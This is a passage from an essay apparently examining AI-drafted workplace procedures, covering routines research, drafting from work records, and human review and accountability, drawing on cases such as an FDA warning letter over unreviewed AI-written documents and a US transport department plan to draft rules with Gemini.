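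A language model can write the step without the operators and fitters first arguing over who should do the check. Its draft may give the check to "the responsible person", which reads well but doesn't settle the dispute. Or it may name the supervisor, if that is the usual arrangement in the texts it learned from. If the document then goes into a binder, the operators and fitters will probably keep disagreeing at the pump, and Pentland and Feldman's warning applies. If the company builds it into permit software that accepts only a supervisor's login, it has overruled the fitters without any discussion, and D'Adderio's warning applies.

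In a second 2008 study, D'Adderio examined what happens when a procedure that embodies a truce at one site moves to another. She followed a global manufacturer as it transferred a complex production capability between two of its units. A central computer model held a codified version of the routines. Assumptions from the original site shaped the work at the new one, and using the model there also changed the model. An AI draft also brings in assumptions from elsewhere, but they come from a mixture of sources that nobody at the plant can contact to ask why a step is there.

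D'Adderio quotes earlier researchers on what it takes to copy a successful practice. Someone has to find a language for recording it, produce a flowchart or similar document, and then put that general description into practice, which creates a new routine suited to the new place. A language model can produce the document in a minute, but people still have to put it into practice, and a manager who gets the document that quickly may not have planned for that work.

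The loss is easy to overstate. Where a head office or consultant used to write the procedures alone, AI has no crew discussion to remove. Crews can also settle who does what in training or on the first few shifts with a new procedure. People often find it easier to object to a draft than to fill a blank page, so a model's wrong answer about who checks the pump might start the argument sooner. A study could test for the loss by having some crews write a procedure from scratch and others start from an AI draft, then asking each member separately who does what. If the crews that started from a draft gave less consistent answers, the draft would have left them with less shared understanding, even if both documents were equally accurate.

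### Early studies of generative AI in routines

Research on generative AI in workplace routines has begun to appear. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 show how people fit the tools into their work, but none directly examines procedures that an AI wrote, so they are only indirectly relevant.

Juell-Skielse, Askenas and Hjalmarsson Jordanius (2025), in *Design Affordances of Generative AI in Routines*, studied developers in four cases from different industries who were redesigning routines around generative AI. Using focus groups, observation, documents and interviews, they identified four paths by which developers came to understand what the technology could do, and found that the path affected what the developers built into the routine. They leave the question of how people carry out the redesigned routines to future research. Pentland and Feldman would expect most of the difficulty to arise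 at that stage.

For a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Enacting Large Language Models at Work*, Klenk (2026) shadowed and interviewed seven employees of a small German electronics manufacturer in two rounds. The employees used AI for limited mental tasks. Typically, an employee framed the task, had the AI carry it out, and then checked and refined the result. Their ways of prompting gradually became routines themselves. A study of seven people in one firm can't show whether this pattern is common. If people draft procedures in the same way, the person who frames the request and checks the answer decides how much the procedure reflects conditions at the site.

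*Exploring the Impacts of Generative AI on Artistic Innovation Routines* (Chu, Baxter and Liu, 2025) is the most detailed of the three. It examines a Chinese producer of stage shows, with over 300 staff, that approved generative AI across the firm in March 2023. From then until November, Chu sat in on 14 management meetings, shadowed staff and interviewed producers, designers and technicians. Staff thought the tools saved a lot of time on some tasks and little on others. One estimated the gain at 70 percent for concept images and 5 percent for streaming video.

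The order of the work changed as well. Before AI, the directors talked, the designers took notes, and drawings came back days or weeks later, by which time the directors had sometimes changed their minds. The producers didn't invite technicians to the design meetings, and the technicians judged feasibility afterwards. With AI, somebody could type in an idea during the meeting and everyone could see a picture of it. The producers began inviting the technicians, one of whom said, "If it is unrealistic by our experience, we can point it out directly." In one meeting, an executive director showed an AI-generated stage with a pond five centimetres deep. The group realised that the pond made video screens in the floor less likely. When the designer said the stage should rotate, the chief technician raised concerns about its speed and, given the water, the electrical wiring. They decided nothing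 that day, but the designer kept the pictures.

Chu and colleagues conclude that the ostensive aspect of the routine had changed, because steps that people had thought of as a sequence now took place together. Management had encouraged use of the tools but had not designed the new sequence, which grew out of how people used them. The description of the old sequence relies on staff memories and company files, because the researchers began observing in the month the firm adopted the tools. Senior staff agreed with that description when the researchers returned in October 2024.

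At this company, fast drafts led to more discussion between trades, the opposite of what the pump example would suggest. This is partly because a technician can see water next to wiring in a picture, whereas nothing in a lockout procedure that omits compressed air shows a fitter that it is missing. The pictures were also only proposals, made in meetings the company already held, and nobody had to work from them the next morning. A plant could treat a draft procedure the same way, by generating it in front of the operators and fitters and asking them to find what is wrong with it. It would first have to invite them, as the producers invited the technicians.

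## The case that AI drafting can bring documents closer to practice

Drafting a procedure in front of the people who will use it is one way to get their knowledge into the text. Advocates of AI drafting believe that models can also draw on records of the work and keep documents current at a price organisations will pay. They compare AI drafts with existing manuals, many of which are poor. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Assistant for Anatomical Pathology Laboratories* (Pires, Perezhohin and Castelli, 2026) describes printed manuals and PDFs in laboratories that examine tissue samples as often outdated, fragmented and hard to search. The Safety Mag's *The human-AI symphony*, an article for safety managers, describes companies with thousands of procedures they know are poor and no staff to fix them.

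Reviewing each of the 2,184 documents at Carl Horsley's organisation every two years, the longer interval in the EPA's guide, would mean finishing 1,092 a year, or more than four every working day. If a review took two days on average, this would occupy about ten people full-time. Few organisations will pay for that, so the documents become outdated. Even a supervisor who knows that a step is obsolete may not ask for a rewrite that will take weeks. If a model can produce the revised text in minutes, small corrections become worth making, and the document has a chance of staying accurate as the work changes.

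People who have used AI to prepare workplace documents report large time savings. The Safety Mag's *Revolutionizing safety through AI-assisted documents* describes using NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads, to draft safety policies for a plastics manufacturer, which cut the writing time by about two-thirds. On the Oxford e-Research Centre's website, a staff member handing work over to a new team describes creating more than 20 procedures in less than a day, partly from meeting transcripts. Michigan Tech's *Proceed with Caution* (2026), a set of slides on AI in safety documents, puts the time to translate material for workers at three hours instead of three to five days. These figures come from people's accounts of their own projects and appear to be round estimates. They measure writing time, not how well the documents fit the work. The plastics company's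 drafts also contained invented information and passages carried over from unrelated policies, and the model had trouble specifying what each role must do, the sort of question operators and fitters have to settle between themselves.

Models can also check documents against one another, which is tedious for people and easy to put off. The Safety Mag recommends having a model search every procedure for common traps, such as a decision the worker must make without guidance or an action hidden inside a warning. The model marks the passages and suggests changes for a person to approve. In one project, the writers had NotebookLM compare draft policies with ISO 45001, an international standard for safety management. It found missing requirements, particularly on consulting workers, that experienced safety professionals had overlooked.

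A procedure can pass all these checks and still include a step for closing a valve that the plant removed last year. The same limit applies to a system that Mallouhy, Alqahtani and Lardhi built at King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals in Saudi Arabia. *AI-Powered Standard Operating Procedure Generation and Optimization Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes the system, which writes procedures for chemistry laboratories. The user chooses sections, such as safety or calibration, and the software retrieves relevant passages from equipment manuals and scientific literature for the model to draw on. This should make the model invent less, and Mallouhy and colleagues report that the system saves considerable time. But a manual describes how the manufacturer expects people to use the instrument, so a draft based on one can be accurate about the instrument and still not match how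 the laboratory uses it.

### Finding the pattern in records of work

A model can bring a document closer to practice only if it is given material from practice. One company recorded a machinist explaining how to run a computer-controlled milling machine, from set-up to shutdown, and gave ChatGPT the transcript along with the plant's existing procedures. According to The Safety Mag, this produced a well-structured first draft, though a person still had to check the steps against actual conditions. An interview with one machinist leaves out whatever that machinist forgot to mention or does without thinking. Records of many people doing the job can fill some of those gaps.

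The first step is to collect those records. Software in hospitals and offices often produces an event log, a table that gives at least the case, the activity and the time for each entry. Manual work in factories leaves few such entries, so *Seeing the Process Through the Worker's Eyes* (2026) creates them from video that workers recorded with head-mounted cameras. One AI model writes a timed description of each video. The system compiles a list of activities for each factory from these descriptions, and a second model converts each description into events using only names on the list. The system extracted 10,698 events from videos of 59 workers in six factories. One of the researchers checked 42 events and judged 86 percent strictly correct. The check compared the events with the written descriptions, not the videos, so it could not catch errors in the descriptions themselves.

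Maintenance departments already keep written records, but these can be hard to read. A typical work order reads "Parb.- Dryer elevator brg chng", which means that somebody changed a bearing on the dryer elevator but omits why the bearing failed. Raj (2026), in *Plant Memory*, tested whether software could interpret such notes. Real notes are confidential, so Raj generated 400 with known answers, imitating a rice-processing plant's records. Raj's hand-written rules identified the type of failure, such as bearing wear or belt slippage, with 88.9 percent accuracy, compared with 55.4 percent for a language model alone.

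Many of the model's errors came from the label "preventive", which plants often put on real repairs. The model took the label literally and classed worn-out parts as planned maintenance. When Raj let the model override the rules, 99 failures disappeared from the results. Under a procedure drafted from those results, staff might keep replacing a part on schedule when they should be finding out why it wears out.

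The comparison is biased towards the rules, because Raj wrote their list of abbreviations alongside the vocabulary that generated the notes. Raj also tested only one model, with one prompt and at low reasoning effort. A stronger model on real notes might do better than the rules. In the final design, the model reads the notes as a second check. When its answer differs from a rule's, the rule's answer stands but moves up the technician's list of items to check. Plant Memory does not write procedures, but software that drafts them from work orders would need to get this stage right.

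Once the records are readable, the next step is to find the usual path through the job and its variations. *ThreadNet* (Pentland, 2016) describes a program that does this by drawing the narrative networks that Pentland and Feldman had proposed. Their field notes contained only fragments of routines, because an observer sees one action at a time. Pentland calls the sequence of actions in one case a thread. The table shows two threads from a Texas call centre, where a special unit investigated problems that staff could not resolve on the first call. The numbers are Pentland's codes for kinds of action, and the names are the computer systems that employees used.

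| Step | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, Venice | 1, Venice |
| 2 | 29, FILM | 24, Venice |
| 3 | 29, FILM | 24, CitiSmart |
| 4 | 24, Venice | 10, Word |
| 5 | 21, Venice | 22, Venice |
| 6 | 21, Venice | 6, Venice |
| 7 | 10, Venice | 7, CitiSmart |
| 8 | 7, CitiSmart | |

ThreadNet draws an arrow for each pair of neighbouring actions and labels it with the number of times the second followed the first. The first case contributes arrows from 1 to 29 and from 29 back to itself, among others. The two cases share no arrows, although both start at 1, pass through 24 and then 10, and finish at 7. If the points stand for computer systems instead of actions, the cases look more alike, because both include a move from Venice to CitiSmart. How orderly the work appears therefore depends partly on the categories the analyst chose.

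The diagram's arrows permit the sequence 1, 24, 21, 10, 7, which neither employee followed. Pentland stresses that nobody ever observes the whole network and that the program constructs it. Anyone who drafts a procedure from such a diagram should therefore check each proposed path against complete threads. Pentland also warns that an analyst can always divide actions into smaller ones, and that the record often breaks off when people stop to think or someone interrupts them.

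Workers may not follow a common path at the level of single actions. In the six factories, nearly every sequence was unique because workers chose when to fit cleaning and fetching around the main task. Clearer patterns emerged when the researchers grouped the actions into 12 to 24 broader phases per factory. A procedure for such work should probably fix the order of the phases and let workers choose the order within each phase, except where safety depends on the order. That would also suit the workers in the petrochemical interviews who wanted shorter documents.

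### From the pattern to a tested draft

Before drafting, someone has to ask workers why they depart from the written procedure. *Seeing the Signs of Workarounds* (Beerepoot, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a study at a Dutch hospital that compared event logs with the official handbook and then surveyed nurses about the differences. The handbook told nurses to order a dietician's visit when a patient's malnutrition score reached 3 out of 7. The log also showed visits for patients with lower scores, which an auditor might have taken for waste. The nurses explained that patients who have trouble swallowing and need tube feeding can score below 3 and still benefit from a dietician. A better procedure would add that condition. Nurses also screened some patients before formal admission, which saved time on the ward and had no obvious drawback, so the handbook could allow it.

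The model can then write a draft from the old procedure, the observed paths, the workers' reasons and the relevant manuals, but it may replace an unusual local practice with the standard one. Kourani, Antonov and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested ten models on four business processes, such as handling a sales order. They altered the records by reversing the order of the steps or shuffling the steps' names, then asked each model for a formal diagram of the process. Of the 80 diagrams drawn from altered event logs, 20 clearly resembled the textbook process more than the one in the log. Instructing the models to ignore background knowledge and rely on the input reduced this to 10. The models made more of these errors when working from written descriptions than from logs.

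The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the alterations were extreme. It makes no sense for a company to confirm an order before the customer has enquired, so a model might reasonably treat the data as garbled. Real local practices are usually more plausible. A model may therefore be more likely to keep them, but if it does replace one, a reviewer may find the error harder to see. Software could help by listing every pair of consecutive steps in the draft that never occurs in the records. A person would then find out where each pair came from. Some pairs will be inventions, while others will include safety steps that the crew always skips but the procedure should keep.

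The draft then needs a trial on the job. Xiao, An and colleagues (2026) report a cycle of trial and correction in *OmegaUse-SOP*, though here AI agents follow the procedure. An expert performs a task in PVsyst, a program for designing solar power installations, while the system records each click and keystroke with a screenshot. A model turns the recording into written steps, and the expert adds what the recording can't show, such as which values change from one project to the next. An agent then tries the procedure, and the expert corrects it. In one trial the agent used a value from the demonstration instead of the one the user had asked for, so the expert wrote a rule that the user's value takes priority.

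Each of three models completed all five test tasks with the finished procedures, compared with one, two and three tasks without them. The model that had completed one task completed two when given the raw recording instead of the written steps. These figures count the best of three attempts, so they don't measure how often an agent would fail in daily use. Xiao and colleagues also didn't test procedures that an expert wrote from memory, so their results don't show whether starting from a recorded demonstration works better.

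A trial with a human crew would take longer, but workers can object to a step as well as fail at it. None of these studies measured the gap between procedure and practice in a human workplace before and after a model revised the procedure from records. The evidence so far supports parts of the method, and the full cycle has been tested best on software tasks, where a computer can record every action.

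### Objections to drafting from records

Records show what people did but not why, and a log can mislead even about what they did. At the Dutch hospital, nurses had to measure patients' vital signs before nine in the morning and enter them in the computer immediately. One nurse took the measurements at 08:00 and entered them at 11:04. A drafter who saw only the entry time would conclude that the nurse had checked the patient late, and might write a stricter rule. The nurses said that they were under pressure before the doctors' visits and that portable computers were scarce around nine, a shortage that a stricter rule would not fix.

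Advocates can reply that they can use records to decide what to ask. Raj's Plant Memory does this when a machine has failed in the same way at least twice and fewer than half of the failures have a reliably known cause. The system writes a question and suggests asking the technician who has worked on those repairs most often. Raj has not yet tested whether technicians will answer. Other work leaves no record to prompt a question, as when a fitter listens to a pump before opening it. Beerepoot and colleagues found 51 workarounds by observing and interviewing staff at five healthcare organisations, then chose eight that looked feasible to trace in data from a sixth, a hospital. They traced all eight, but because they had picked suitable ones, the result does not show what share of workarounds a log can reveal. Interviews and observation are still necessary, and they take time that a manager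 may have hoped AI would save.

A second worry is that writing down a workaround will make it look acceptable. Beerepoot and van de Weerd (2018), in *Prevent, Redesign, Adopt or Ignore*, studied a hospital ward where a second nurse had to check certain medicines before a colleague gave them to a patient. Sometimes the second nurse supplied a personal code without checking. A model given an honest description of this and told to document how the ward works could turn the shortcut into an official step. The computer log might not reveal the shortcut, since it could show a completed check.

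Beerepoot and van de Weerd answer this by separating the description of a workaround from the decision about it. Managers can prevent the workaround, adopt it, redesign the process or leave it alone. The researchers described 12 workarounds to the head of the ward, who chose to adopt none and usually wanted to prevent them or redesign the process. The study ended before they could see whether he did so. Redesign can remove the reason for a dangerous habit. For example, one trainee doctor logged in under a physician's name every morning because his own account did not let him do his work, and a new type of account would have solved the problem. With AI drafting, managers have to decide what to do about a workaround before the model writes the procedure. The diagrams that Ashraf and colleagues used to link steps to their purposes could help them make that decision.

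The same ward had a discharge checklist written without any local information. It came from the hospital's software supplier and was designed for a default hospital. Some of its tasks were irrelevant to the ward, and some nurses ignored the whole list. The head of the ward had not known that staff could create their own. Nurses might also ignore a generic AI draft, but a model could help them write a list for their own patients in an afternoon.

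Recording people at work is also surveillance, and it can change what they do. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied a huge mobile phone factory in China, using observers who worked on the production lines and a field experiment. Workers hid what they were doing when managers could see them. According to LAist's summary, they followed the official procedures when watched and otherwise used faster methods of their own. A curtain between workers and managers raised productivity by 10 to 15 percent. Markovitz Consulting quotes a worker in the paper as explaining, "we need to fix first, explain later." If a company filmed such a line, it might record workers following the old manual only because they were being filmed. A model would then write a new procedure much like the old one, and managers would wrongly conclude that workers had been following the manual all along.

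Using existing records avoids the need for new cameras, but workers may start writing their notes differently once they know that managers analyse them. *Seeing the Process Through the Worker's Eyes* recommends obtaining consent, limiting access, and using the results to improve workstations instead of judging individuals. However, it also compares five workers on the same finishing job and reports that the share of time they spent directly on the product ranged from 67 to 97 percent, which a manager could easily use to rank them.

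Crew members would have more protection if they controlled the recording. They could film themselves, draft the procedure with a model, delete the video and pass on only the text. Nobody has tested this arrangement, though Bernstein's curtain gives some reason to think that privacy from managers helps people work well. Workers at the phone factory did share ideas with their supervisors, according to Markovitz Consulting, so they were not hiding everything. A crew might still leave out a shortcut it expected managers to ban, especially if the last person who admitted to one was punished.

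## The case that accountable human review is the remedy

Somebody has to approve a procedure before the organisation uses it, whether it began with a crew filming its own work or a manager typing one line into a chatbot. Regulators care less about which tool drafted it than about whether a competent, named person checked it and will answer for it. An employer may start from a chatbot, a consultant's report or a trade association's template, but is responsible for the outcome in every case.

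One argument for naming a person, made in the theoretical paper *Communicative Infrastructures for Organisational AI*, is that proposals, approvals and instructions get their meaning only when identifiable people issue them in recognised roles. Otherwise an organisation may struggle to reconstruct how it reached a decision and who took responsibility for it. In Tobin's story of the jamming machine, investigators could ask the safety manager why maintenance staff never saw the draft. A chatbot would also generate a plausible answer, even though it never decided who should see the draft.

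Accountability also gives people a reason to read procedures carefully, because a manager, unlike a model, could be fined or prosecuted for approving a bad one.

### A drug maker that relied on its AI agent

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took this position in *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter to the manufacturer of that name in Livonia, Michigan, which made homeopathic drugs, including some labelled for relief from shingles and genital herpes. FDA investigators spent three days there in October 2025, and the agency set out their findings in the letter the following April.

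Purolea told the investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had written its drug specifications (the standards a product must meet), its procedures, and its master production or control records (the instructions for making and checking each batch). A federal regulation, 21 CFR 211.22(c), requires a drug maker's quality unit to approve or reject procedures and specifications that affect the quality of its drugs. The FDA wrote that a firm using AI to create such documents must review them to ensure they are accurate and comply with manufacturing rules. Purolea had not done so, and the agency cited it for violating 211.22(c). The regulation is much older than language models, and a firm that used a freelance writer's procedures without checking them would also violate it.

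Purolea had also sold its products without process validation, which means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably makes products that meet their specifications. When investigators pointed this out, the firm replied that it had not known validation was legally required because its AI agent never told it.

A reviewer could have read every procedure the agent wrote, found each sentence correct and still not noticed that the firm had skipped a whole activity. The reviewer would have needed to know the regulations from another source, and Purolea seems to have been relying on the agent for that knowledge. The FDA's instructions therefore require more than proofreading. If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear whatever the agent produces. The FDA also said the firm should hire a qualified consultant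 to audit the entire operation.

The investigators also saw insects, filth, leaves and clutter in several areas, and a loading door that exposed manufacturing to the outdoors when open. The firm had released products without testing them for microbes and had relied on its suppliers' certificates without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. The FDA lists these violations separately from its finding on AI and does not attribute them to the AI-written documents. It also doesn't quote those documents or identify a mistake in them. Purolea may have had a sound cleaning procedure that nobody followed, or no cleaning procedure at all. An AI-written specification may have left out the microbial tests, or staff may have ignored one that included them. The letter makes clear what the FDA expects of drug makers that use AI, but it doesn't show how much the AI contributed to these violations.

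### What employers in New Brunswick have to check

In September, Canadian HR Reporter's *WorkSafeNB warns employers* (2026) described an advisory from WorkSafeNB, the workplace safety regulator in New Brunswick, Canada, about a pattern of errors it had seen in AI-written safety documents. Some policies cited other provinces' laws or American safety standards. Some documents were inaccurate or incomplete, left out hazards specific to the workplace or procedures that the law requires, or raised concerns about privacy and confidentiality.

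Catching these errors takes different kinds of knowledge. Anyone with the New Brunswick regulations open can see that a policy cites Ontario's, even without knowing what the business does. A missing hazard is harder to catch, because the reviewer has to know the workplace and think of something that isn't on the page. The same person may not be able to catch both kinds of error.

WorkSafeNB allows employers to draft with AI but tells them to verify the content before using it, and says that AI "does not replace your duty to exercise due diligence". In Canadian safety law, an employer charged with an offence can avoid conviction by proving due diligence, meaning that it took all reasonable precautions in the circumstances, according to French-language guidance from the Canadian Centre for Occupational Health and Safety (CCHST in French). The proof has to come from what the employer did before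 the accident. Written policies and procedures can help, which gives employers a reason to produce documents quickly, but a policy that cites another province's law would be poor evidence of care.

Three years earlier, the same centre had warned about AI drafting with the example of Lee, who owns a small landscaping business (CCOHS, 2023). Lee hires a handful of seasonal workers and has ChatGPT write safety guidelines for them to read, but doesn't train them. The centre asks whether the workers know how to use all their tools, and what happens if the information is out of date or somebody has a question. Reviewing the guidelines could correct outdated information, but even perfect guidelines would leave the workers without practice on the tools.

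Many New Brunswick employers need such documents. According to *OHS in New Brunswick*, a guide from the Canadian Federation of Independent Business (CFIB), every business with five or more employees must have a written safety policy. Those with more than 20 regular employees also need a safety programme that includes written work procedures and checks on whether the programme works. The federation offers members a policy template and notes that WorkSafeNB also has examples. Canadian HR Reporter does not give the number of errors, so it is unclear whether AI-written policies contain more errors than policies copied from such templates.

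The federation also tells employers to draft policies in consultation with the joint health and safety committee, which includes representatives of both workers and managers. If the committee takes this seriously, it may do more than the employer's signature to fit a policy to the work, because some of its members do that work. Workers themselves seem to place responsibility higher up, blaming leaders and safety teams when unreviewed AI documents cause injury, according to Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026).

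### Federal regulations in 20 minutes

Some government agencies want to use AI to draft the rules that others must follow. In January 2026, the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with a version of Google's Gemini model. ProPublica based its report on department records and interviews with six employees. The department regulates aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains that carry toxic chemicals, among other things.

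Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told a meeting that it "shouldn't take you more than 20 minutes" to get a draft rule from Gemini. Writing a complex rule can take months or years, but he wanted the department to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for the White House office that reviews regulations, in 30 days. According to notes of the meeting, Zerzan said the department wanted "good enough" and didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one.

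More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration the month before. One of them recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and entered some keywords, and Gemini produced a document resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency announces and explains a rule it intends to make. One employee noticed that it seemed to lack the rule itself, the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations and that airlines or pipeline operators would have to obey. That text can be a small share of the pages but contain most of the decisions, so staff might still have to make most of them even if Gemini did 80 to 90 percent of the writing.

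Three people at the demonstration said the presenter showed little concern about false statements in the drafts, because staff would deal with them. One employee concluded that their jobs would be "to proofread this machine product". The department also had fewer people to check the drafts. It had lost a net total of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in the year since President Trump returned to office, and more than 100 of those who left were attorneys.

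An employee briefed on the matter told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished rule for the Federal Aviation Administration. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort. Four senior technology officials in the administration said they knew of no plan to use AI this way at other agencies, and two of them doubted Zerzan's claim.

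### What the law asks of an agency

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and then issue a final rule with a detailed justification. Courts can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, lists faults that the Supreme Court has said will make a rule arbitrary, including relying on factors that Congress did not intend the agency to consider, giving an explanation that conflicts with the evidence, and entirely failing to consider an important aspect of the problem. A court can therefore set aside a rule because of an omission, even if every statement in the rule is true.

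An agency gives its reasons in the preamble of a regulatory document, and a court will look there to see whether it made a reasoned decision. The presenter at the demonstration reportedly dismissed most of what goes into these preambles as "word salad". If officials choose a rule and then have a model write the reasons, they may publish an argument that played no part in their decision. If they let the model choose the rule as well, it's unclear in what sense the agency made the decision.

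Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, thinks there are reasonable arguments that an agency can't meet its duties by just proofreading a model's output. Officials would have to confirm for themselves that the reasoning is complete and reliable, which could take as much human judgement as writing an ordinary rule. Ascher acknowledges that no court has tested these arguments. But in cases about earlier computer models, courts have long held that the agency, not the computer, is responsible for a policy decision.

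Supporters of AI drafting can point out that slow rulemaking also does harm. When a pipeline rule takes four years to revise, the old rule stays in force with any flaws it has. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, reports that proponents expect AI to strengthen regulators' technical capacity and help the public take part. Even Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, sees considerable uses for it, and suggests that models could review research, argue against a proposal before the public sees it, and help staff answer comments. Agencies would treat the model like a junior employee, whose work can be very useful but always goes to someone senior for a proper check.

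Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, told ProPublica that it made sense to try the tools, but with a lot of scepticism. Mike Horton, formerly the department's acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. Models have improved since January, so objections based on their mistakes may weaken. But greater accuracy would not settle how much risk of a pipeline explosion is acceptable at what cost, and critics want an official to make that judgement and defend it.

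Another dispute concerns what officials need to know about the model. Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, says that people generally can't tell how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that this makes things difficult for agencies that owe the public a reasoned decision. According to Notice & Comment, the usual federal method for buying commercial products makes the problem worse, because it doesn't let agencies force suppliers to disclose training data or audit logs. The article concludes that agencies generally can't comply with the Act if they make rules using a model bought this way.

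That conclusion seems too broad for a model that only helps with wording. If an official has checked every claim in a paragraph against the evidence, the training data of the model that wrote it matters little. Training data matters much more if the model selects which regulations to repeal or sorts the comments that officials read, because officials never see what the model leaves out.

### What the department has done since

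Two months before the demonstration, the U.S. Department of Transportation acknowledged in its *DOT AI Strategy Part III Compliance Plan* (2025) that it had a gap in the core technical capabilities needed to carry out its AI projects at scale.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), issued in April and effective in May, requires staff to follow set steps for economic analysis, internal clearance and public comment when they write rules. Rules that would cost the economy $100 million or more a year need an additional public notice, either before or after the proposal. Drafting a rule in 20 minutes does not shorten any of these steps. The department also has to identify at least ten existing regulatory burdens to revoke for each significant new regulation. Because repealing a regulation normally requires its own proposal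 and justification, this policy could greatly increase the amount of drafting and make Gemini more attractive.

By August the department was using AI agents to sort public comments and detect their sentiment, as Lee reports from its published plans. Other agencies have gone further in using AI to draft rules, or have the means to. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favours strong regulation, says that the housing department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau use a tool called SweetREX in rulemaking. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, says SweetREX could pick out regulations to eliminate, draft the proposal, analyse the comments and draft the final rule. By its account, human oversight or approval would be at the agency's discretion, so an agency could skip the check that the FDA requires of a drug maker.

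Outsiders have little chance of finding out whether an agency properly reviewed an AI's draft. In an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), Dooling writes that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings and that AI-written text can pass undetected. A company that wanted to challenge a rule because nobody had properly reviewed the AI's draft would first have to learn that the draft existed. Courts also apply the presumption of regularity, which means they assume officials have done their jobs properly unless there is clear evidence that they haven't. Dooling thinks this may have been acceptable when people could assume that agencies wrote their own rules.

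A senior official signs a regulation, but the public usually doesn't know which staff wrote or checked it. Federal rulemaking therefore has an accountable signatory but doesn't meet the fuller standard of a named person known to have done the review. Ascher wants agencies to disclose when they have used AI in a rule. Public Citizen cites similar advice from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to agencies' procedures. The conference suggested that agencies might prioritise transparency partly because it makes their AI-based decisions easier to review.

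### When approval is only a signature

Requiring a named approver does not ensure that anyone checks the text against the work. An approver's signature can be as ambiguous as the mechanics' sign-offs that Dekker described. The signature may mean that a fitter tried every step at the machine, or that a manager found the layout neat and the tone professional. Michigan Tech warns that understaffed teams reviewing complex AI-written procedures rely too much on grammar and layout. Ascher fears that officials will approve drafts without checking them even when they have time to do so, though measurement is needed to establish how often reviewers miss omissions in fluent drafts.

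The workload encourages reviewers to sign quickly. Final rules often run to hundreds of pages. At two minutes a page, an official would need ten hours to read 300 pages once, without checking any citations. If a model can produce several such drafts in a morning and the number of reviewers stays the same, each draft will get less attention unless most of them wait. Somebody at Horsley's organisation presumably approved each of its documents, but many were still out of date.

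Personal liability can also make procedures worse. A manager who may have to defend a procedure in court has a reason to keep every precaution the model suggests, because leaving one out might look negligent after an accident. The procedure gets longer and workers skip more of it. Investigators can then find a step that somebody failed to follow, which leaves the manager better protected than the worker.

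Regulators would probably reply that a signature without a review does not satisfy the duty. The FDA told Purolea to ensure that its documents were accurate and "actually compliant", and criticised its quality unit for failing to ensure that procedures were "established or followed". Process validation requires a drug maker to test its process on real production, so a written method that doesn't work should fail before the drug reaches a customer. A Canadian employer pleading due diligence has to show what it did to prevent the accident, and a court may well find initials on the last page insufficient.

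This reply works best where somebody inspects the workplace. The FDA's investigators could see the insects, but they knew about the AI agents because Purolea told them. If the firm had kept quiet and added a signature to each document, the investigators would have found it much harder to show that nobody had reviewed the documents. The inspection also came after the products had gone on sale, and some had not yet expired when the FDA wrote its letter.

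Organisations could make it harder to sign off a procedure without checking it by recording what the reviewer did. Michigan Tech says a real compliance system keeps records of who reviewed a procedure and how the employer verified that it worked. For the jamming machine, a useful entry would name the fitter who isolated it using the draft, give the date, and note that a cylinder still held pressure after the power was off. "Approved by the safety manager" would not be enough. Somebody could still invent a detailed test, but that is a more serious and deliberate act than signing an unread page.

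Ascher also recommends that officials reviewing a model's output see the prompts that produced it. The same practice would suit a factory. A maintenance supervisor who saw the generic prompt in Tobin's story would have known not to rely on the draft for that machine's air lines.

Ascher argues that agencies shouldn't use a model for tasks where checking its output would take as much effort as doing the analysis themselves. A lawyer can easily check a model's claim that a rule is consistent with one court decision, but checking that it is consistent with every relevant decision means redoing most of the research. Finding the hazards of a job is more like checking every decision. To confirm that a draft has missed none, a reviewer has to go to the machine and look for them, which is the work the draft appeared to save. This standard would rule out having a model identify the hazards and a manager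 sign off on them. It would allow a crew to identify the hazards and have a model write them up, since checking the write-up against the crew's list takes minutes.

The remedy also depends on the organisation having someone competent to do the review. Purolea turned to AI for regulatory knowledge it lacked, so appointing one of its existing staff as reviewer might have changed little. The FDA said the firm should hire a qualified consultant, which may cost far more than the AI agent did. A business like Lee's may be able to get much of the missing knowledge more cheaply. An experienced landscaper could go through the guidelines with the new workers beside the mowers and saws, and cross out any errors.

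## The case for procedures that machines follow exactly

Lee's landscapers would need judgement to follow even corrected guidelines. Many engineers who build agents want procedures that leave much less to judgement. They reason that a machine doesn't get bored or pick up habits from colleagues, so if it departs from a procedure, the text was probably unclear or nothing made it carry out the step. Engineers can fix both by writing more precisely and having software control and check each step.

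Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, argue that under such control, the main question for an organisation deciding whether to trust an agent becomes whether the process is correct. People who know the work can answer that in advance without knowing anything about machine learning. This would give the crew or the fitter a clear role, but the argument holds only if they can foresee the cases the agent will meet, which resilience engineers doubt.

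### Words with fixed meanings

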